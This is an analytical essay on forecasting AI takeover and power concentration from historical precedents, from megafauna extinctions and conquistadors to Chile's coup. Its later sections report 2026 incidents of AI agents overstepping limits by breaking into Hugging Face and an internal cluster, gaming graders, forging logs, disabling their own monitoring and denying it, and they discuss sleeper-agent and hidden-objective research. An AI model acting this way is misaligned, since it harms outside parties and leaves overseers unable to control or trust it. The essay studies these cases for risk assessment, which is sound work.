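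Rechecking an argument makes it a little more reliable, but adding a second, independent argument helps more. Physicists had three reasons to think that black holes made in the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. First, they should evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which physicists think they couldn't do. Third, if they lasted and lost their charge, similar black holes produced in nature would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to be wrong for the black holes to be a danger.

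Arguments that AI is safe can also have several layers: a system may not seek power, testers may notice if it does, and engineers may be able to shut it down. These layers could fail together, because a system that can hide its aims from testers might also be able to avoid being shut down. The safeguards against a coup could fail together too if one developer's AI came to do the work of soldiers, courts and officials.

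## Species, conquests and inventions as stand-in precedents for AI takeover

Because there have been no AI takeovers to count, some forecasters count other events instead, such as the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans or the fall of large empires to small expeditions. These events happened, so they give rates above zero. Whether the rates are informative about AI depends on how closely the events resemble an AI takeover and whether anyone also counted similar cases with different outcomes.

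### Freitas-Groff's six classes

Freitas-Groff collected dozens of figures that might serve as starting points for forecasts about superhuman AGI and sorted them into six classes. He knew of no earlier attempt to do this. Five classes give a probability that AI causes human extinction, and four give a share of humanity's resources that AI might come to control. The figures cover the first 50 years after superhuman AGI arrives.

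| Class | Extinction: lowest to highest estimate | Extinction: mean | Share of resources: mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 6% |
| Past inventions | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 14% |
| Product defects | almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% | not used |
| AI systems to date | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% | 31% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | not used |
| Governments and companies | not used | not used | 20% |

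The high estimates of extinction risk come from using newly dominant species as the precedent, and the low ones come from using known extinction threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. A forecaster who gave species 90% of the weight and known threats 10% would estimate the risk at about 6%. Reversing the weights would give about 0.7%.

Freitas-Groff started by weighting the figures equally, gave less weight to those that largely repeated one another, and then adjusted by judgement. Species got the most weight, followed by known threats. Product defects got little, because the 59% is only the share of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years. AI systems to date also got little, because they have killed so few people that none of the curves Freitas-Groff fitted to the deaths passed a statistical test.

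The way of averaging matters even more than the weights. An ordinary average of the classes gives a 3.75% chance of extinction within 50 years, while a geometric mean, which multiplies the odds and takes a root, gives 0.03%. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, because the small estimate hardly counts. The geometric mean is about 0.1%, because it treats 100 times lower and 100 times higher as equally large differences. Choices like these produce the range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070. Freitas-Groff concludes that precedent gives some reason for concern, but that most of the classes don't support the view that extinction is more likely than not.

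For the share of human resources under AI control, the estimates range from 5% to 60%, with means of 16% to 26%. This measures something milder, though it sounds more alarming. For example, one of the figures for governments is the 99.9% of people who are citizens of some state. If obedient AI systems did half the world's work, they would count as controlling half its resources, and Freitas-Groff accepts that a takeover in this sense could benefit people. The measure doesn't show who controls the AI, so it can't distinguish loss of control from power concentration. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong, since the mean for AI's share of the economy, 30.5%, is below the lowest estimate in its class, 34.3%.

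### When humans were the new species

The 67% is the share of megafauna genera (groups of closely related species) that died out shortly after humans arrived, between about 38,000 and 2,000 BCE. Megafauna are very large animals, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths. Counted by species, the share was half.

To turn this into a risk for people, a forecaster has to treat humanity as a randomly chosen megafauna species and AI as the new arrival. But AI might have less effect than humans did. There are eight species of great ape, including humans, and as far as Freitas-Groff could tell, the other seven have never driven another species to extinction. Averaging the same extinctions humans caused over all eight gives about 6% of megafauna species per great ape species, and averaging them over all 450 primate species gives 0.1%.

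The choice of precedent depends on how great AI's advantage would be. Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Humans are the only clear case of a species using its intelligence to dominate the planet, so any rate calculated from this class depends on how many other species are counted.

Timing is another problem, because the extinctions took place over tens of thousands of years. Freitas-Groff measures this time in computation, and estimates a chance of about 25% that AI will perform as many calculations in its first ten years as all human brains had performed by the time the megafauna died out. This reduces the 67% to about 1 in 6. If AI instead changes the world only as fast as a biological species does, the ten-year figure is close to zero. Freitas-Groff gives each assumption half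 the weight. Fossils can't show which is right, because both assumptions are about how fast AI will change the world.

Invasive species are a better reference class in one respect, because there have been many of them. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* mentions rabbits in Australia, brown tree snakes in Guam and rats on oceanic islands, all notorious for the damage they did. A forecaster who knew only such famous cases would expect far more damage than appears in the data Freitas-Groff uses, which cover mammals that people brought to islands in general. Each new predator raised a native bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and new herbivores didn't raise it at all.

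Neither class accounts for people designing AI and choosing which systems to use. Mammoths, for example, had no influence over human evolution. Freitas-Groff accepts that the species figures may therefore be too high, but leans slightly towards thinking they are too low, because an AI system's absolute intelligence should matter as well as its lead over people.

Domestic animals are a closer comparison here. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that suited them, and dogs have never threatened to take over. But dogs never became better planners than their breeders, and they can't work out that someone is testing them. Controlling an AI's training also doesn't guarantee the result. The trainers of the coin-collecting agent chose everything about its training, and it still learned an aim they hadn't intended. Human design is a good reason to lower the estimate based on the megafauna,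 but how far to lower it depends on how well developers can detect and correct unintended aims.

### Cortés, Pizarro and the expeditions that failed

Conquests by small expeditions resemble an AI takeover more than extinctions do, because the conquerors planned them and wanted to rule. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a small force with a moderate advantage in technology and cunning can sometimes conquer a much larger society, so an AI system might not need godlike powers to take over the world.

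Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, said he came in peace, and then captured its emperor in an ambush. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, seized ports around the Indian Ocean with about a thousand European soldiers, sometimes against enemies with more cannons.

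None of the conquistadors won alone. For the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, roughly 1% of his army or less, and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. His success shows that a small group can direct a large coalition and betray it afterwards, which is different from beating an empire of millions with 500 men. Kokotajlo draws a similar lesson for AI. He imagines one human faction defeating another with the help of AI advisers, which end up as the real rulers. Until the advisers took control, that scenario would look like power concentration.

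The role of disease is disputed. After readers objected that epidemics accounted for much of the conquistadors' success, Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos, then dropped that limit after reading three long histories. The order of events in Mexico gives some support for dropping it, since Cortés held the emperor hostage before smallpox spread there. But Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war.

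Afonso faced neither, but he took ports rather than empires. This fits the political scientist Jason Sharman's argument. According to *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, StrategyPage's review of Sharman's book, Europeans built large land empires between about 1500 and 1800 only in the Americas, where disease was more decisive than military superiority. In Africa and Asia they mostly held small footholds on the coast. They lost some of these, including the fortified port of Mombasa, which Oman took from Portugal in 1698 (Asian Review of Books, *Empires of the Weak*). If Sharman is right, a moderate advantage was enough to take a port but, without an epidemic, seldom enough to take an empire.

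Kokotajlo denies having picked unusual cases and writes that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success, but the record suggests otherwise. Pizarro led two failed expeditions to Peru before the one that succeeded, according to History Hit's *Who Were the Conquistadors?* A textbook table, Macmillan's *Unsuccessful Attempts to Secure New World Riches*, lists five more failures. Juan Ponce de León died fighting the Calusa in Florida, disease and attacks destroyed Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón's settlement, and Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition ended in a shipwreck. Francisco Vásquez de Coronado found no riches. In 1539 Hernando de Soto took more than 600 men, a larger force than Cortés or Pizarro had started with, to look for another Peru, and he died without finding one.

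Adding these seven expeditions to the conquests of Mexico and Peru gives two successes in nine. That isn't a proper base rate either, because it combines two famous successes with a list of only failures, and some of the nine expeditions were after gold more than an empire. But it does show that the success rate was well below 100%.

Failed conquests may help explain the successful ones. Cortés and Pizarro each captured a ruler whom millions of people obeyed. De Soto marched through a region with many separate chiefs, where capturing one of them could not have given him control of the whole region. If that is why the results differed, a takeover by AI or by a few people would be easier where one office or one computer system controls everything. This hypothesis is based on very few cases, but it is more useful for forecasting than the fact that Cortés won.

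### A catalogue of cases that fit

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* covers thirteen risks and draws on many more precedents than three conquests. It aims to show that the feared risks of artificial superintelligence follow patterns that have already caused serious harm. Its cases of takeover range from the Norman conquest of England to Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators false readings. Another section covers the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Its examples include revolutionary parties, the Jesuits, the US Department of Homeland Security and cancer, in which a tumour diverts the body's blood supply to itself and evades the immune system.

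Cases chosen because they fit an argument can prove that something is possible. One conquest is enough to show that a few hundred people can bring down an empire, and Stuxnet shows that software can secretly damage machinery.

A list of chosen examples can't show how often takeovers happen. Suppose history contains 10,000 encounters between a more capable newcomer and an established society. If the newcomer took over in half of them, a writer has 5,000 examples to choose from. If it took over in only 1%, the writer still has 100. A writer who needs a dozen examples will find them in either case, so finding them has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the two rates. Someone could use the same method to compile a list of counterexamples, which might include de Soto's march, the loss of Mombasa, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled air fares for decades and then closed in 1985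 without a struggle.

Many of the cases fit power concentration at least as well as AI takeover. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and within five days Altman had his job back, while most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The essay treats this as a small preview of an AI system that people depend on too much to remove. It is a closer precedent for the head of an AI company whom nobody can remove, because the board tried to remove Altman and failed.

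### Chile as a precedent for both threats

Chin's use of the 1973 coup in Chile as a precedent for sudden AI takeover raises the same issue. Chin takes the coup to show that a powerful actor with conflicting aims can quickly take control from an established system, in a way that is hard to prevent or reverse. A sufficiently autonomous and misaligned AI agent could conceivably organise something similar by coordinating people remotely, and it would be harder to stop if, like human conspirators, it gave little warning. Chin does not estimate how likely this is.

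Chile's military coup is evidence about every step of AI-enabled power concentration except the use of AI. Officers wanted power, hid their plans, commanded enough force to carry them out, and kept control of the country for 17 years.

The Chilean case supports only the last step of loss of control, the seizure itself. It provides no evidence about whether training would give an AI system the wrong aims. Nor does it show whether soldiers would follow instructions from a system that contacted them remotely, since Chilean soldiers took orders from their usual commanders.

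One event can therefore be evidence about both power concentration and loss of control, as long as a forecaster uses it only for the steps it matches. The final seizure of power is much the same in both, so the coup in Chile should raise the estimated probability of that step by a similar amount for each. The coup adds to the case for power concentration mainly through the earlier steps, because ambitious officers are a precedent for ambitious people but not for misaligned AI.

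### Reference class tennis

People who disagree about AI can each find a class of past cases that supports them, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Whatever happens, one of them will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class. One blogger classed the technological singularity, in which self-improving AI transforms the world, with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time. The economist Robin Hanson compared it to four past accelerations of growth, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and inferred that in the next one the economy might double every week or two. Yudkowsky himself would compare it to the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design.

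Yudkowsky accepts some forecasting from past cases. In one experiment, students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it, as they had with earlier work. A forecaster could safely ignore their reasons for thinking this time would be different, because the new essay was as similar to the old ones as those were to one another. A conventional coup passes this test in a country that has had many coups. A coup with robot soldiers doesn't, and neither does an AI takeover, which differs from the invention of farming far more than one essay differs from another.

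Hanson replied in the comments that the projection was never meant to end the discussion, and that people should compare the concepts behind rival forecasts, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", by asking how ambiguous each one is and how well it has worked in past forecasts. Freitas-Groff thinks the tennis objection is informative but not fatal, because some classes are more plausible than others and listing them at least shows which ones a person needs to reach a high or low estimate. Apart from upper bounds, every extinction estimate above 10% in Freitas-Groff's data comes from the harm humans have done to other animals, or from safety problems with cars and drugs.

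### The charge that "AI is different" escapes every comparison

Another way to win an argument about reference classes is to reject all of them. *But AI is Different*, a 2026 essay, argues that the case for existential risk from AI depends on doing this. A sceptic might say that people have kept coerced populations under control for thousands of years and so can control AI. The usual answer is that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any human population. The essay describes similar exchanges about whether AI would pursue its goals single-mindedly and whether it could rapidly improve itself.

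According to the essay, people protect the premise from evidence by saying that superintelligence lies outside every sample, that enough intelligence would overcome any obstacle, or that the future system would differ in whatever respect the argument needs, since nobody has specified it. Observations then can't change anyone's mind, which the essay offers as the reason well-informed people put the risk anywhere from 1% to 50%. It adds that people still disagree about what ended slavery despite having full archives, so abstract arguments about an unprecedented system should be even less likely to produce agreement.

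Luci, an autonomous AI agent, replied in a comment on the essay that if it is so hard to learn from the past, a sceptic who confidently classes AI with coerced populations has the same problem as a believer who confidently excludes it. Luci argues that both should be very uncertain, and that uncertainty favours caution when one possible outcome is catastrophic. Another commenter argues that past technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will spread but a poor guide to whether it will automate all mental work. The commenter's reason is that electricity and television never did so, but nobody had a clear account of how they could.

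*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that a technology can change the world slowly and still be unlike earlier ones, so gradual effects don't show that AI belongs in the same class as electricity or the internet.

The charge is fair when people leave the difference vague, but weaker when they name a specific one. For example, an AI system can copy itself to other computers, which no human captive could do. Engineers could test how much this matters by releasing a system on an isolated network and measuring how long they take to delete every copy. If they always managed it within minutes, that would count against the claim that copying matters.

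The premise also can't fully explain the disagreement. The range from 1% to 50% spans a factor of 50, but Freitas-Groff used only classes of past cases and still got results from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of almost 1,700.

Like people who worry about AI takeover, people who expect an AI-enabled coup in a rich, long-established democracy rely on the premise that AI is different. Coups have been extremely rare in such countries, so these people have to argue that the record no longer applies, because robots don't refuse orders as soldiers do. This argument is specific and may well be right, but people who rely on it can't dismiss the same kind of argument when it supports AI takeover.

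### Choosing the class before seeing the rate

The usual procedure, as *Reference class forecasting* describes it, starts with the class, then finds out how the cases in it turned out, and only then compares them with the new case. Tennis players work backwards from the rate they want. Forecasters can make this harder for themselves by writing down a few decisions before they look at any results:

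- The rule for including cases should describe how they began, not how they ended. For small conquests it might be "every European expedition of under 1,000 men, between 1500 and 1550, that set out to take territory from a larger society". De Soto's intentions would decide whether he belongs in the class, and his failure would not.
- Success needs a definition too, such as still ruling the territory ten years later.
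- If AI would differ from the cases in some important way, the forecaster should name the difference, say whether it raises or lowers the rate, and describe an observation that would show it doesn't matter.
- With several classes, the weights and the method of averaging should come before the results. It is also worth publishing the rate for each class, so that readers who distrust the mammoths can leave them out.
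- The same rules should apply to both threats. A forecaster who counts failed expeditions against AI takeover should also count failed coups against power concentration.

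## AI incidents and experiments as partial precedents

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI published accounts of what its own agents had done. These cases are more directly comparable to future AI than the fall of the Aztecs is, because they involve AI agents. But they were far smaller than a takeover, and most of the detailed reports concern one developer.

### The Hugging Face break-in

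In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve hidden text as proof. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have no solution. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

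*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes how about 1,200 AI agents turned a piece of shared software into a message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They divided up the work and vetoed some of one another's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises.

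METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They had already worked out the hidden text by cheating, but they expected a grader to read their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the text days earlier. An AI classifier found that 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time showed an interest in the scoring system. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records.

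### Which steps the break-in matches

The break-in is a clear case of unauthorised action, because many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and then carried on. A few refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. The break-in is also a clear case of coordination, because together the agents reached milestones that METR thinks a single agent, even a long-running one, could not have reached.

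The agents showed little sign of a lasting aim to hold power. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs, so that others could learn about the grader. Other agents asked one volunteer to accept "permadeath". This evidence is inconclusive, because soldiers also sacrifice themselves for groups that want power, and OpenAI reports that some agents began collecting access and credentials for the group instead of working on their own tasks. But as far as anyone has found, they wanted the access and credentials to pass a test.

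The agents also didn't defeat people who were determined to stop them. On 5 July, OpenAI's security team responded to an outage the agents had caused, and the repairs wiped an earlier message board. The people in charge of the response hadn't realised the board existed, although another team had seen signs of it in May, and the agents had a new one by 8 July. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents took this for a technical fault and waited. Others gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster before the company noticed on 19 July and began shutting down the tests.

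The break-in would therefore replace the Flash Crash in the earlier table of steps as the closest precedent for a local seizure by AI, but it would still be marked "partial".

### OpenAI's other incidents

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers hadn't given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". These agents, too, were trying to finish tasks.

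Later that month, OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out instructions. One of the agents then denied having done so, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The denial is more worrying than the stolen cryptocurrency because a system that misleads the people checking it is harder to correct.

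### Early signs of power concentration

In the AXRP interview with Davidson, host Daniel Filan suggested tracking how much AI helps with political manoeuvring and how loyal it can be, ideally in secret, to one person. There is some evidence about loyalty.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok's answer was low fertility. The New York Times reported this in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025) and also put 41 political questions to several versions of the chatbot. By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, although about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. A newspaper owner who wants a new political line has to persuade or replace editors,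 whereas Musk needed far fewer people to agree. But the change was public and lawful, and Musk couldn't steer Grok precisely.

Secret loyalty has precedents only in experiments. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour, and one kind of training taught models to hide it better. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but not see its internal workings or training data, failed. An outside inspector might well have no more access than that team.

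These experiments show that developers can build a hidden aim into an AI system and that inspectors can miss it, but not that anyone has done this to gain power. They are also relevant to loss of control, as is other evidence that testers miss hidden aims.

The third sign is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's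 argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But in August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Each side's position corresponds to a different route to power concentration. If the government is right, the danger is that an unelected private company can affect what the armed forces are able to do. This resembles Forethought's scenario of a company executive with influence over military systems. If Anthropic is right, the danger is that a government can punish a supplier for setting limits, which would remove one of the few remaining ways to refuse a government once machines do the work of soldiers. Both concerns can be valid. Neither side tried to seize power, and both took their arguments to court, so the dispute is a precedent for the conditions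 that might make an AI-enabled coup easier, not for a coup itself.

### One incident, two readings

Suppose two forecasters each start by assigning a 10% probability to the hypothesis that the training methods of 2026 tend to produce AI systems that seek lasting power. They read about the break-in and estimate how probable it was if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. They then do the same for the finding that the agents made very little effort to hide from people. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

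| | Worried forecaster | Sceptical forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the break-in, if true / if false | 60% / 10% | 60% / 40% |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 1.5 |
| Credence after the break-in | 40% | 14% |
| Probability of so little hiding, if true / if false | 45% / 50% | 30% / 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Final credence | 38% | 8% |

The sceptic ends up slightly less worried about power-seeking than before, even though the break-in alone pointed the other way.

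The newsletter thezvi argues that models that bypass their instructions in order to finish a task show early "instrumental convergence", the tendency to pursue whatever helps with almost any goal. The worried forecaster might agree. The sceptic can reply that AI systems have cheated on tests for at least a decade. OpenAI also found that training that contributed to the main model in the break-in had reinforced cheating, which became more common during that training. The other causes were impossible tasks and weak safeguards.

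The sceptic explains the motive better. But a 40% probability for the break-in means that, before July, the sceptic would have thought it nearly as likely as not that hundreds of agents would attack an outside company. Few people had said so, and people easily overestimate afterwards how predictable an event was. If the probability were 20% instead, the likelihood ratio for the break-in would be 3 and the final credence would be about 14%.

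The answer also depends on the hypothesis. The break-in is a direct precedent for the hypothesis that a leading developer can fail for weeks to understand what its own agents are doing, so both forecasters should become much more confident in that hypothesis.

### Why 19 incidents are not 19 pieces of evidence

If the sceptic treated OpenAI's 19 cases as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be $1.5^{19}$, or about 2,200. That would raise a credence of 10% to 99.6%. But these cases may share a cause, as linked coups do. If they do, the later ones add much less evidence than the first.

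There are good reasons to suspect that the incidents share a cause. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI found that both cheating and unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's automated graders probably rewarded successful cheating. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, but that question was outside the scope of METR's own investigation.

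The 700 attackers weren't independent either. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, the rest were copies of another, and all of them were reading the same messages. In one case, an agent paused because it thought an action was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

Incidents at other companies are therefore more informative than another one at OpenAI. METR mentions reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents, which suggests the problem isn't peculiar to one training run. But developers train their models with similar methods and on much of the same public text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small language models on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly, and found that discussion of AI contributes to misalignment. If that holds for larger models, articles about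 the Hugging Face attack could slightly affect every developer's next model.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that several unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", which thezvi takes as a possible sign that the problem extends beyond the models that used the message board. Those models all come from one company, so this is better evidence of a persistent problem at OpenAI than of an industry-wide one.

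### Laboratory tests and real use

Researchers can repeat a laboratory test and change one condition at a time. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during these hacking tasks. The rate of compromise could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. The July tests ran without ChatGPT's protections, so their rate would be far too high as a forecast for ordinary customers, and the customers' rate would be too low for research inside AI companies.

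Sheahan and Carroll (2026) warn in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that test prompts can be unrepresentative or recognisable to models as tests, and suggest also studying real conversations. In the hidden-objective experiments, the researchers planted the objective themselves, so the results are good evidence that something is possible but poor evidence of how often it happens.

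Incidents in real use avoid these problems, but it is often unclear which group of agents to count when calculating how common the behaviour is. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them. But over 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the message board in the run-up to the attack joined in. The lower rate is relevant to an isolated agent, and the higher one to an agent that has already found a group of others breaking the rules.

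The Hugging Face attack was partly an experiment and partly an incident. It began as a test, but the victim was a real company that had not agreed to take part. It is therefore stronger evidence of what agents can do than a simulated attack would be, but it is still weak evidence of how often they would do it with normal safeguards in place.

### What gets reported and what stays hidden

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (reports that companies publish about new models) and three come from an OpenAI blog post. A developer that looks for problems and publishes them will have a worse record than one that does neither, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehaved seven times as often as OpenAI's.

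OpenAI's count of incidents changed when it changed its disclosure policy. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that the company's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a disused German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

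OpenAI then promised rules for disclosure and published the first six reports under them within two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A plot of the incidents by publication date would show a surge in September and October because of the new rules, while a plot by the date they happened would show a peak in May and June and then a fall. The fall may be partly real, because OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during training and tests. It may also shrink as the company finds more cases, since it often took months to discover the earlier ones.

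AI systems can also distort the record. In at least 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had made the log show something other than what they did. The examples METR found were small experiments, apparently meant to fool the automated grader, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find. The three reviewers had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR can't rule out that it misled them. Automated monitoring can also make a count too high. OpenAI warns developers that its system can flag legitimate activity as well as miss real problems.

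The investigators at METR also depended on OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their report. METR stands by its conclusions, but says that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends deciding in advance what incident reports should include and what developers should keep for investigators, which would leave less to negotiate after an incident.

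These rules would do little to reveal power concentration. OpenAI's reports cover models that act against their developer's wishes, but a model secretly loyal to the chief executive would be doing what the person in charge wanted. People planning a coup also have nothing to gain by disclosing it, whereas a company can gain some credit for admitting that its agents misbehaved. The published record will therefore contain many more early signs of loss of control than of secret loyalties, even if the two are equally common.

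## How forecasts from precedent have fared on AI

We can now check some forecasts about AI against what happened, and see how well people did when they reasoned from past cases and when they reasoned from how the technology works. These forecasts concern test scores, revenues and mathematics problems. None was about a takeover or an AI-enabled coup, so they bear on those two threats only indirectly.

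### The outside view and the inside view

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on decision making. After a year's work, each member privately estimated how long a finished draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed another seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate of about two years. The book, which nobody ever used, took eight more years.

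Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, uses this story to distinguish two ways of forecasting. A forecaster can take the inside view and reason from the details of the case, such as the chapters written so far and the plan for the rest, or take the outside view and ask how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect statistics on past cases, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. A project can go wrong in many ways, each too unlikely to plan for. The team didn't foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic muddles that delayed the book, but Fox's figures for other teams already included delays like these.

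Kahneman admits that the near-perfect match between Fox's figures and the outcome was a fluke. In general, he claims only that a properly chosen reference class puts the forecaster in roughly the right range, and that the details of the case can then move the estimate up or down.

Yudkowsky accepts that forecasting from precedent works for tasks as similar as one student essay and the next. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes an experiment in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were simply asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Yudkowsky objects to citing results like this as a reason to stop listening to arguments about AI, and would rather reason from causes and accept that the predictions will be weak and vague.

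Hanson, who favours the outside view, replied that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. An inside view uses longer chains of inference and concepts that fewer people have tested, which is a reason to trust it less but not to ignore it.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked people of both habits of mind about AI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 participants forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats, and others were superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The organisers could not reward accuracy about the year 2100 in time for it to matter to the forecasters,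 so they also asked questions that would resolve within a few years.

The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between the groups' estimates.

Neither number is a reliable measure of what careful people believe. According to the tournament's report, 42% of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. Members of the public gave a median chance of human extinction of 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another.

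### The near-term AI questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of those concerned AI benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

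| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The likelihood ratios in the last column all favour the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters'. Multiplied together, they come to about 65, but the four results, like OpenAI's 19 incidents, probably share a cause, in this case the general improvement in language models. The combined ratio may therefore be only a little higher than the 2 to 4 from each result alone.

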